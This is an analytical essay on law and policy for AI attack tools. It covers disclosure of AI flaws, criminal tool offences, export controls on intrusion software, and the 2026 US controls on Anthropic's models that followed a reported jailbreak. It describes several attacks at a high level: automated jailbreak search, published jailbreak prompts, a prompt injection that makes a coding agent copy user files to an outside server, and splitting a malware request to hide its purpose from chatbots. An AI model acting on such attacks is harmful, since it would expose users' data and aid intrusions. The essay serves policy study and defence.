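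Much of the exploit code that people publish with AI doesn't work. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, already 87 per cent of the total for 2025. They accepted 45 per cent of the new exploits on GitHub, down from about 51 per cent in earlier years. They most often rejected a project because it contained no exploit, only a placeholder, a program that checked for the flaw, or a summary, often written by AI. The next most common reason was fake AI-generated code.

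These fakes harm defenders more than attackers. They seem to fool few human readers, but Peterson warns that many commercial security products treat any exploit on GitHub as a sign of risk without checking it. A company that uses such a product may rush to fix a flaw with no working exploit before a more urgent one. Attackers can run the code and move on if it fails. Counts of public exploits are therefore becoming a worse measure of how much help attackers get.

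The large number of reports has led at least one well-known project to handle more of them in public. Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that many other products rely on, have accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public. More than 90 per cent of recent submissions fell below the severity level that still qualifies for private handling. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, argues that working in the open lets more people help assess and fix flaws. The policy is sensible if flaws are rated correctly, because keeping minor ones secret takes up scarce time and offers little protection. But if a serious flaw were rated too low, attackers would be able to see it before a patch existed.

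### Disclosure rules for AI flaws

The usual compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the maker about a flaw and allows time for a fix before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. Without a deadline, a maker could keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

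Researchers have used the same procedure for hosted AI models. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that a simple request could make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data. They reported the problem to OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later. The procedure worked reasonably well because one company controlled the product.

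A method that works on many models is much harder to handle. Also in 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, with code that searched for strings of text to get past guardrails. They warned the major AI companies first. The companies could block the strings in the paper, but anyone with the code could generate more. The team argued that any determined group would have discovered the method anyway, which is the first condition in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. That claim is hard to check, and researchers who want to publish have an interest in believing it.

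There is also no agreement on what counts as an AI flaw or whom to tell. Musser and colleagues recommended that researchers and companies experiment with extending existing security procedures to AI, but those procedures assume a defined fault in a particular product. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report form, a shared centre that would pass reports to every affected developer, and a promise from companies not to punish good-faith researchers. A shared centre would save researchers from having to notify a dozen companies separately, but criminals would want to steal its collection of working attacks.

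Academic conferences set their own rules, which can conflict. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy tells authors that giving a product's maker 45 to 90 days' notice of a flaw before publication is consistent with their ethical obligations. Since 2025, USENIX Security has expected authors to share their code and data or explain why they can't. It also requires them to discuss the ethics of their work. An author with a dangerous tool can satisfy both conferences by withholding it and giving reasons, but reviewers then have less to check. Hosting sites also limit the exploit code they carry.

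Staged release is an alternative to publishing everything at once or withholding it. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk, so it first released only the smallest of four versions. It released the larger ones over the next nine months while it and outside researchers looked for misuse. In August, two graduate students released a copy of the largest version, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released its own in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the model, but the students' copy shows that one developer can control a method only briefly once others understand it.

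Researchers can publish work on an attack while holding back only the most usable parts. They might describe a method but omit the successful prompts, share the code only with researchers whose identity they have checked, or publish examples that work only on retired models. These limits help most when rebuilding the missing part takes real skill, and hardly at all if a reader can ask an AI agent to reconstruct the code from the paper.

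### The prompts from the Malla study

In their study of criminal chatbots, Lin and colleagues published the jailbreak prompts they had collected. Sellers were already using these prompts, so the study didn't introduce them to the criminal market. AI companies could test their models against the published prompts, and other researchers could check the findings. Publication may also have hurt the sellers, because a business that mostly resells someone else's model has little left to charge for once its prompt is free.

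However, the sellers had been hiding the prompts from their customers, so publishing the collection gave anyone free access, in one place, to material that criminals had previously had to buy or discover. A company might block the exact wording and still miss a small variation. Lin and colleagues could have sent the prompts to the affected companies and released them to other researchers on request, which would have kept most of the scientific value.

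Publication probably did little lasting harm, since OpenAI soon retired several of the models behind the services, and criminals who want an open-weight model without guardrails can already download one. The case for immediate publication would be weaker for a new jailbreak that reliably worked on one of the strongest hosted models. Giving the company a few weeks' private notice would hinder researchers little and give it a chance to respond before the prompt became public.

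## Criminal law on making, selling and possessing attack tools

Criminal law applies even to sellers who would ignore voluntary disclosure rules. Most computer crimes consist of entering a system, intercepting its messages or damaging its data without permission. A tool offence lets police act earlier, against a person who has made, sold or obtained an attack tool, even if nobody has used it yet.

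Attack code, like a crowbar, has lawful uses. Carrying a crowbar is normally a crime only if the carrier intends to break in. For attack code, legislators can limit the offence to tools designed mainly for crime, to people who intend or expect a crime, or to cases that meet both conditions.

### Tool offences in treaties and national law

The model for most of these laws is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime.

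| Law | Conduct | Items | State of mind | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making, selling, obtaining for use, importing, distributing, possessing | Devices and programs designed or adapted mainly for computer crime; passwords and access codes | Intent that someone use the item for a listed crime | Express exception |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, Article 11 | Much the same | Much the same | The same | Express exception |
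| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | As in Budapest, but not possession | Programs designed or adapted mainly for computer crime; passwords and access codes | The same | Only in the preamble |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying, offering, obtaining | Any article, including data | Intent or, for suppliers, belief that criminal use is likely | None |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Making, obtaining, selling, distributing | Programs whose purpose is computer crime; passwords and access codes | Preparing a crime | None, but a court has read the section narrowly |

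The Budapest Convention covers tools made primarily for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. Its drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise between covering only tools made exclusively for crime, which prosecutors could hardly ever have proved, and covering every tool and relying on intent alone. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) helps countries apply the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it, so national courts have to decide what a program is primarily for.

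The convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The offence differs between parties because a state can opt out of most of Article 6, though not the ban on selling or distributing passwords and access codes. The United States, for example, reserved the right not to apply the article to tools for damaging data or disrupting systems.

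The UN treaty would extend nearly the same rule to more countries. Seventy-two states signed it when it opened in October 2025, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. India and Norway signed only in late September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* page. The page also lists Azerbaijan's ratification in April 2026 but gives no date for the treaty to take effect. Even after it takes effect, states will usually have to pass their own laws. Vietnam has declared the treaty's provisions "non-self-executing", meaning they do not operate as Vietnamese law by themselves.

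The EU directive lets member states exempt minor cases. Its preamble says that a tool particularly suitable for crime may still have been made for legitimate testing, and therefore requires direct intent that the tool be used to commit a crime.

The UK offence is wider than the others. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to ordinary programs as well as malware, and carries up to two years in prison. A supplier is guilty if they believe the article is "likely to be used" to commit a computer crime or help with one, even if they have no criminal purpose themselves.

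That wording is hard to apply to anyone who publishes a tool to strangers. Suppose one in every 100 people who download a program will use it to break into a computer. If 500 people download it, the chance that at least one of them will do so is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99 per cent. The publisher has committed no offence if "likely" refers to each copy, but if it refers to the program as a whole, the section covers almost every popular testing tool. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has widespread legitimate uses and is sold through legitimate channels. That should protect the publishers of well-known toolkits, but the guidance does not bind a court.

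Germany's section 202c caused similar alarm when it took effect in 2007. The head of a security company, a university teacher and a computer user took complaints to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected them as inadmissible in May 2009 because the section didn't put the complainants at risk of prosecution. The court held that the section covers a program only if someone wrote or altered it for a criminal purpose and there are outward signs of that purpose, such as the program's design or the way its maker advertises it. It isn't enough that the program is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable. A tester who obtains real malware to examine a client's system, with the client's consent, isn't preparing a crime.

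### Whether these laws reach attacks on AI

All five offences depend on another crime, usually accessing a computer or damaging data without permission. Whether they cover an AI attack tool therefore depends on what the tool helps someone do.

These laws apply most clearly to stolen access, because API keys and session cookies work as access codes. Selling stolen keys, as Microsoft alleged in its Storm-2139 lawsuit, is close to what the drafters meant to cover. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone designed the key for crime.

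A prompt injection can also lead to an ordinary computer crime, such as stealing private email. The hidden text could be an "article" under the UK Act, because the term includes data. A German prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a paragraph of plain English is a computer program. This is arguable, since the paragraph instructs a machine, but it would stretch the usual meaning of "program".

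Laws against attack tools fit jailbreaks poorly, because the user normally has an account and permission to send messages, and the answer isn't somebody else's private data. Getting a forbidden answer breaks the company's terms, but is hard to call breaking into its computer. A seller who markets a jailbreak as a way to write ransomware is at greater legal risk, at least in the UK, where it is enough that the article will "assist in" a later computer crime.

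For adversarial patterns, the nearest crime is system interference, which the Budapest Convention defines as seriously hindering a computer's functioning by entering or altering data. A camera that fails to recognise a person in a patterned jumper is still recording, so a conviction seems unlikely. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), by Ryan Calo and colleagues, examined this question under American law and found no clear answer. The question may seldom matter for serious harm, because someone who alters a road sign to make a car crash has committed ordinary crimes whether or not the act counts as hacking.

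Uncensored models have so many legal uses, such as erotic role-play, that a prosecutor would struggle to show that someone had designed a typical one mainly for computer crime. But a seller who relabels the same model as a hacking assistant and offers it to ransomware gangs has provided the kind of outward sign of criminal purpose that the German court wanted. The seller of a useless chatbot advertised for crime may therefore be easier to prosecute than the maker of a capable one whose terms of use forbid crime.

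### Florida's ban on plate-obscuring devices

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by naming a particular tool. Florida did this in HB 253, which took effect on 1 October 2025 (WOGX, *Florida license plate law*). The new section applies to devices designed or adapted to be fitted to a vehicle for purposes such as flipping its plate out of sight, or interfering with the plate's "detectability" or with the ability to record its number (Florida Senate, *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties*, 2025). The definition seems to include a cover with a computed pattern that confuses only software, because a cover doesn't have to hide the plate from people.

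| Conduct | Offence | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Buying or possessing a device | Second-degree misdemeanor | 60 days |
| Making, selling, offering or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanor | 1 year |
| Using one to help commit a crime or avoid arrest for it | Third-degree felony | 5 years |

Unlike the computer-crime treaties, the section does not require buyers or sellers to intend any further crime, and it has no exception for research. It applies according to the purpose for which someone designed the device. Read literally, it makes it a crime for an engineer in Florida to print such a cover to test a camera on private land.

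A defendant might argue that a printed film is not a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device". This argument would help sellers more than drivers, because Florida already prohibited drivers from attaching various substances and coverings to a plate, and the Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) raised obscuring a plate from a traffic infraction to a misdemeanor. Clothing printed with number plates seems to fall outside both rules because it isn't attached to a vehicle.

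The broad wording also worried people who weren't trying to defeat cameras. WOGX reported that state officials and police had to clear up confusion over whether decorative plate frames had become illegal. The City of Weston told residents that frames were still legal if they didn't obstruct any part of the plate.

### The UK offence on AI tools for child abuse images

Under section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating sexual abuse images of children, or to possess, supply or offer one. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both a retrained model and a website that runs it. The maximum sentence is five years, compared with two under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act.

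Prosecutors do not have to show that anybody used the tool. People accused of possessing or supplying one have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Someone who only possessed it also has a defence if they didn't ask for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. These defences put a burden on the defendant, whereas the Budapest Convention requires the prosecution to prove criminal intent. Hosting companies are not liable for a user's tool if they didn't know about it and removed it promptly once they did.

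A model retrained on abuse images is plainly "made or adapted" for producing them, while an ordinary image generator that a criminal misuses probably is not. Uncensored image models are harder to classify, because a developer who removes the filters to allow legal adult content also makes illegal images easier to produce. Courts will have to decide how much weight to give the developer's purpose.

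The Act provides defences for crime prevention and for the work of the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator, but none for an AI company checking its own model. A company that tests whether its model will produce these images therefore risks committing a crime. In response, the government proposed in November 2025 to let "authorised testers", including technology firms and child-safety charities, check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. This is much tighter than the Budapest exception because ministers decide who may test.

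The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions came into force that June, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence, and its counterparts for Scotland and Northern Ireland, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. DWF lists separate offences on "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate pictures, among the changes already in force. The Home Office published police guidance on those offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October.

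### The legal risk to honest testers

Researchers who test an AI system without its owner's permission can face prosecution for the test itself, even if the tools they use are legal. In the United States the main risk is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond it. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people who are entitled to access information don't exceed their authorisation merely by using it for an improper purpose. This helps researchers who jailbreak a chatbot through an ordinary account, though no court has settled how the ruling applies to AI.

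In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting. Because it concerns security flaws, it also may not protect a researcher who tests whether a model gives racist answers or bad medical advice.

US copyright law also prohibits bypassing technical locks on protected works and trading in tools for doing so. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. One covers good-faith security research, but in October 2024 the Librarian declined to add another for research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI. The Copyright Office reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' terms and account bans rather than from the law on locks. This suggests a lower risk of prosecution, but companies can still obstruct the research.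 The exemptions also cover only bypassing a lock, not distributing tools for it.

Terms of service are a more immediate threat to most researchers than criminal law, because a company can close an account without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for the testing. The first promise is of limited use without the second, because a researcher with no account can't test a hosted model.

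Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. In January 2026 the bug-bounty platform HackerOne published standard safe-harbour terms that its customers can adopt for AI research. These protections are voluntary, so each company chooses what its promise covers, and the promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose system the research affects.

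Belgium has protected security researchers who look for flaws in computer systems without permission since 2023, provided that they report quickly and do no more than necessary. Portugal created a similar exemption in December 2025 for what would otherwise be illegal access or interception. That month the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act. These reforms mainly protect people who examine systems and report flaws. Someone who publishes attack code still has to rely on the limits in how the tool offence is defined.

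### Prosecutions

Prosecutors have used tool offences against sellers of conventional malware services. In 2018 a British court sentenced Goncalo Esteves to two years in prison after he pleaded guilty to computer misuse and money laundering. He sold software that disguised malware from antivirus scanners and ran a site where customers could check whether it worked. The same year an American court sentenced Ruslans Bondars to 14 years for running Scan4You, a similar checking service. American prosecutors had no general tool offence, so they charged Bondars with conspiracy and with helping customers' attacks. They had to connect the service to real intrusions, but the sentence was far longer than section 3A would have allowed.

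There is no well-known conviction for selling a jailbreak, an adversarial pattern or an uncensored text model. Many sellers are anonymous or live where foreign police can't easily reach them, and some sell products that don't work, which makes fraud a simpler charge. Maximum sentences for tool offences are also low, so police have little reason to spend months on a small seller.

The closest case is from Japan, where the Tokyo District Court in October 2024 convicted Ryuki Hayashi, who had no particular technical training, of creating a computer virus with the help of several chatbots. Hayashi had hidden the purpose from the chatbots and asked for the parts separately. The court imposed a suspended sentence of three years. Creating malware is itself an offence in Japan, so the prosecution didn't need to show that Hayashi had attacked anyone or that tricking a chatbot was a crime.

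## Export controls, sanctions and international agreements

Under export controls, a company needs the government's permission to send certain items abroad. Sending them without permission is illegal even if nobody later uses them in a crime. A prosecutor who charges someone with a tool offence, by contrast, usually has to prove what the tool was for or what the seller intended. Governments developed export controls for arms and machinery shipped through ports and airports, but attack code is downloaded, often by a buyer whose country the seller doesn't know.

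### How an export control on software works

In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the Act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of restricted items, each with a classification number (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025). An exporter must determine whether the regulations cover the item, whether it matches the technical description of an entry on the list, whether that entry requires a licence for the country concerned and, if so, whether an exception removes the requirement.

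An American product that isn't on the list still needs a licence if the government has restricted the customer or the use. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

### The rules on intrusion software

The main precedent for controlling attack code comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. It is not a treaty, so each member must write the agreed items into its own law. In 2013 the members adopted a British and French proposal to control intrusion software (Viski, Jones and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls*). European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

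To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox that isolates untrusted code. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal running of a program so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

The members listed the systems and software for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left intrusion software itself off the list because the owner of an infected phone might otherwise have needed a licence to take the phone abroad. With spyware, the control therefore applies to the seller's exploit-building kit and control server, but not to the copy on the victim's phone.

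Security researchers objected that the second part of the definition describes how exploits normally work. "Technology" for developing intrusion software could also include the private explanation of a flaw that a researcher might need to send to a foreign manufacturer. The version the United States proposed in May 2015 included no exception for such work. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. Pindrop, a security company, reported that perhaps no recent regulation had caused as much turmoil in the industry, but it also quoted Katie Moussouris, a technical expert on the American delegation, who thought the situation was less dire than outsiders believed. In 2015 HP, which then ran the Pwn2Own hacking contest, pulled out of the mobile edition in Tokyo because of uncertainty over Japan's version of the rule.

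The United States withdrew its proposal and went back to the other members. In 2017 they agreed that the control on technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure (working on a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it) or cyber incident response (exchanging the information needed to deal with an attack). They also replaced "operation" with the narrower "command and control" and exempted some software updates.

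The American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect the next March. It requires a licence for exports to nearly every country, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports removes the requirement for most customers. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries, and covers few government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia. It also excludes private customers in some of those countries, unless the export is for disclosure or incident response or the customer is, for example, a bank or a hospital. Exporters can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

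The rule took eight years to go from its first text to a version most researchers could accept. Under the final rule, they need some legal advice and occasionally have to apply for a licence. It mainly restrains companies that have a registered office, a compliance department and something to lose by violating it.

### How the rules apply to three AI tools

Nobody wrote these rules with machine learning in mind, and they apply to it unevenly. The classifications below are interpretations of the US rules, because the US government has published no rulings on such products.

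| Item | Published? | On the intrusion-software list? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial-example library | Yes | No | No |
| Private exploit against an AI agent | No | Possibly, depending on its form | Depends on the customer |
| Commercial humanizer | No | No | Only for restricted customers or destinations |
| Commercial packer that hides malware from AI scanners | No | Probably | Yes, for a seller who knows that criminals will use it |

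Export controls on intrusion software don't cover a public library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, because anyone can download it. They probably wouldn't cover it even if its makers kept it private, because altering a photograph so that a classifier misjudges it doesn't extract data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

A private exploit is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher has written a prompt injection that makes a coding agent copy its user's files to an outside server. The attack extracts data, so it meets the second part of the definition of intrusion software. Whether it meets the first depends on what it gets past. An agent's sandbox is clearly a protective countermeasure. Training a model to resist instructions from strangers is a doubtful one, because the rule describes techniques that ensure the safe execution of code. The hidden text may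 not count as software either, just as it may not be a program under German law. Even if it did qualify as intrusion software, it wouldn't be controlled, because intrusion software itself isn't on the list. A kit that generates and delivers prompt injections is more likely to need a licence, as is a private manual on writing them. The researcher could send the manual without a licence to the agent's maker to get the flaw fixed, or in most cases to a testing firm in Germany, but would need one to send it to a Chinese government agency.

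The control list covers only some commercial evasion products. A humanizer, which rewrites an essay to get it past an AI-text detector, isn't on the list because it doesn't touch the detector's computer. A packer that gets a data-stealing program past an antivirus scanner fits the list's wording well, because the scanner is a monitoring tool and the packer helps to generate the program that evades it. But people who rent out packers on criminal forums don't apply for export licences, and if investigators catch them, prosecutors can use ordinary computer-crime charges.

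### Published code and free speech

American export regulations don't apply to most software that is publicly available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting code on an open website is enough to meet this condition. The main exceptions are some encryption software and files for making firearms. The regulations therefore don't cover any of the free toolkits on GitHub or the jailbreak prompts from the Malla study.

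The exclusion leaves researchers who are trying to be careful with more to check. A team can post an attack tool publicly without a licence, but if it decides never to publish the tool and shares it only with vetted colleagues abroad, it has to check the control list, the destination countries and the licence exception. The 2017 changes help if those colleagues are responsible for fixing the flaw, but not if they only want to repeat the experiment.

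The exclusion also has a constitutional background. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption much like a weapon, and officials told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that officials could not require a licence before publication without clear standards, time limits and proper court review. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, so the opinion never became binding precedent.

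Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on a course website, won a narrower but more durable ruling from another appeals court in 2000. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. It also said the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason. The court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the export rules.

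Neither case gives sellers of attack code a general right to export it. Together they make it risky for an American agency to require licences for publishing source code, which helps to explain why none does. The law on model weights is less certain, because the 1999 panel relied on the fact that people read source code, and people do not read a model's billions of weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should have First Amendment protections either way. According to *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

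### European rules and the Pall Mall Process

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation contains the same entries on intrusion software and a similar exclusion for software in the public domain. It also generally excludes software that is sold to the public without restriction and that buyers can install without much help, so a humanizer would probably be exempt even if an entry described it.

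The main addition in the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation is a rule on unlisted cyber-surveillance items. A national authority can require a licence by telling an exporter that such an item may be used for repression or serious human rights violations. Exporters who discover this themselves must notify the authority. The rule could apply to an AI product that covertly extracts and analyses people's messages, even if its method of attack isn't listed. It wouldn't apply to a tool that only makes a classifier fail, because it covers only products designed for covert surveillance. The rule places little burden on researchers, but its strength depends on how officials in the 27 member states apply it. In 2022 the Greek government acknowledged that it had licensed exports of the spyware Predator to Madagascar.

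Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the wider trade in commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware, exploits and hackers for hire. Its opening declaration says that many of these tools have legitimate uses. In April 2025, more than 20 states supported a code of practice on how governments should regulate, buy and use them. Late that year, Britain and France consulted on a companion text for the industry.

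All this is voluntary, and Israel, home to many of the best-known spyware firms, was not among the code's initial supporters. The process still has one advantage over export law. Governments are among the main customers for expensive exploits, so their promises about what they will buy could affect private sales that customs officers would never see. If brokers start selling exploits against AI agents, the code's language is broad enough to cover them. The code can do little about sellers of $15 chatbots, because their customers are not governments.

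### Sanctions and firms that move

Sanctions apply to named sellers rather than to types of product, so nobody has to decide whether a passage of English text counts as software. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware firms NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List, so anyone sending them American goods or software needs a licence. It also listed Positive Technologies and a Singaporean company for trafficking in hacking tools. The Treasury can go further by freezing a target's American assets and forbidding Americans to deal with it. It did this in March 2024 to the Intellexa group, which sells the Predator spyware. In February 2026 it sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker that had bought tools stolen from an American defence contractor.

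Well-known firms struggle to escape the financial and reputational damage of sanctions, but they can often keep trading. In December 2025, Google's researchers found that Intellexa was still supplying customers with new exploits. That month, the US Treasury removed three people linked to the group from its sanctions list.

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) uses the think tank's map of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 to show that sellers systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid any one government's restrictions. QuaDream, an Israeli firm, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers once export controls limited its sales. Investment also crosses borders, which makes it hard to trace who owns a firm. Some countries never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, and others enforce its rules loosely.

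Companies that move operations abroad to avoid export controls can still face prosecution. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence, allegedly through a company in Bulgaria. But the sale took place in 2015, and FinFisher had gone out of business before the charges came. An ordinary software firm can start again under a new name in much less than eight years. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that governments track key staff and investors as well as company names.

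Sanctions can interfere with defensive work. Researchers at Positive Technologies helped expose the "hacker AI" that ran on an ordinary Mistral model. American officials say the firm supported Russian intelligence, which it denies. After the Treasury sanctioned the firm in April 2021, Microsoft dropped it from a programme that gives security firms early notice of flaws. This was a sensible precaution if the officials were right, but it also made the firm's legitimate research harder to use. Sanctions are also of little use against anonymous sellers of jailbreaks and stolen logins.

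### The June 2026 controls on two AI models

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) writes that companies that want to release a leading AI model in the United States now face a de facto licensing system. There is no official one. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two new models off the market.

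On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most capable models the company then offered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was withdrawing both models from every customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time.

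The reason was apparently a jailbreak, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two accounts of it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's guardrails. He described the result as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the method had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

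The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. If Anthropic's is accurate, the dangerous request was almost identical to requests defenders make every day, and no guardrail could block it without also blocking theirs.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without a published rule. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things such a letter might control. The first is the model's weights, which are the clearest case, but they never left Anthropic's servers. The second is particular outputs, which might count as technology if they helped someone develop a controlled product, such as hacking equipment. The third is access itself, but American export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed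 a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law was insufficient.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that a user who queries the model never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that access is enough for model extraction. But the regulations don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable version as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the published-software exclusion. That argument seems weaker, since the company had given the public access to the model without publishing it. Another company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most pressing reason for a court to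 decide.

The government lifted the controls in stages. In late June it let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter reported by DW. Both models were available again on 1 July.

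On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to, and delayed the wider launch until officials approved it in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner and published by the Center for American Progress, bases its case mainly on these events. It is hard to call a government request voluntary when the government had shut down a competitor's product two weeks earlier. The think tank is critical of the administration, but Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and objects instead to the unpublished standards and the lack of a set route to a court.

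Despite its legal problems, the order worked within hours. No government could have so quickly controlled an attack tool that people had already downloaded, or the jailbreak that started the dispute, which is only a way of phrasing a request. Because officials couldn't control the attack method, they controlled the model instead, which is possible only while one company holds the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The framework that the administration completed in August excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

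The controls are therefore strongest against hosted American models, whose owners can already watch for misuse and close accounts. An attacker who lost access to Fable in June could switch to a weaker open model whose use no one monitors. Even hosted models are hard to keep from a particular country. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude nearly 29 million requests. OpenAI and Google have reportedly supplied Singaporean subsidiaries of Chinese companies that the Pentagon links to China's army. This is legal, and spyware firms used much the same route.

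The order immediately hurt legitimate users. Moussouris, whose criticism of the 2015 proposal had been comparatively mild, signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls and wrote that defenders needed the models to find flaws before attackers did. By 2021, the intrusion-software rules had exceptions for this kind of defensive work. The June order had no such exceptions until about two weeks later, when Commerce began adding them for partners it chose.

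The order may also have helped foreign competitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised it as available without borders. They call this a response to the ban. Z.ai can't have built a model overnight, so the ban changed at most the release date and the marketing. The worry about long-term effects is more convincing. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, recalls that strict American rules on encryption, satellites and night-vision equipment encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives. He thinks controlling too little is also dangerous and sees no clearly better choice.

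Because the framework is secret, its harm to research is hard to estimate. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. Conner lists the basic facts that were still unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies under it may share their models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the outside bodies that spent weeks attacking Fable's guardrails before its release, and a ban on sharing models with foreign governments would shut the institute out of the next such test.

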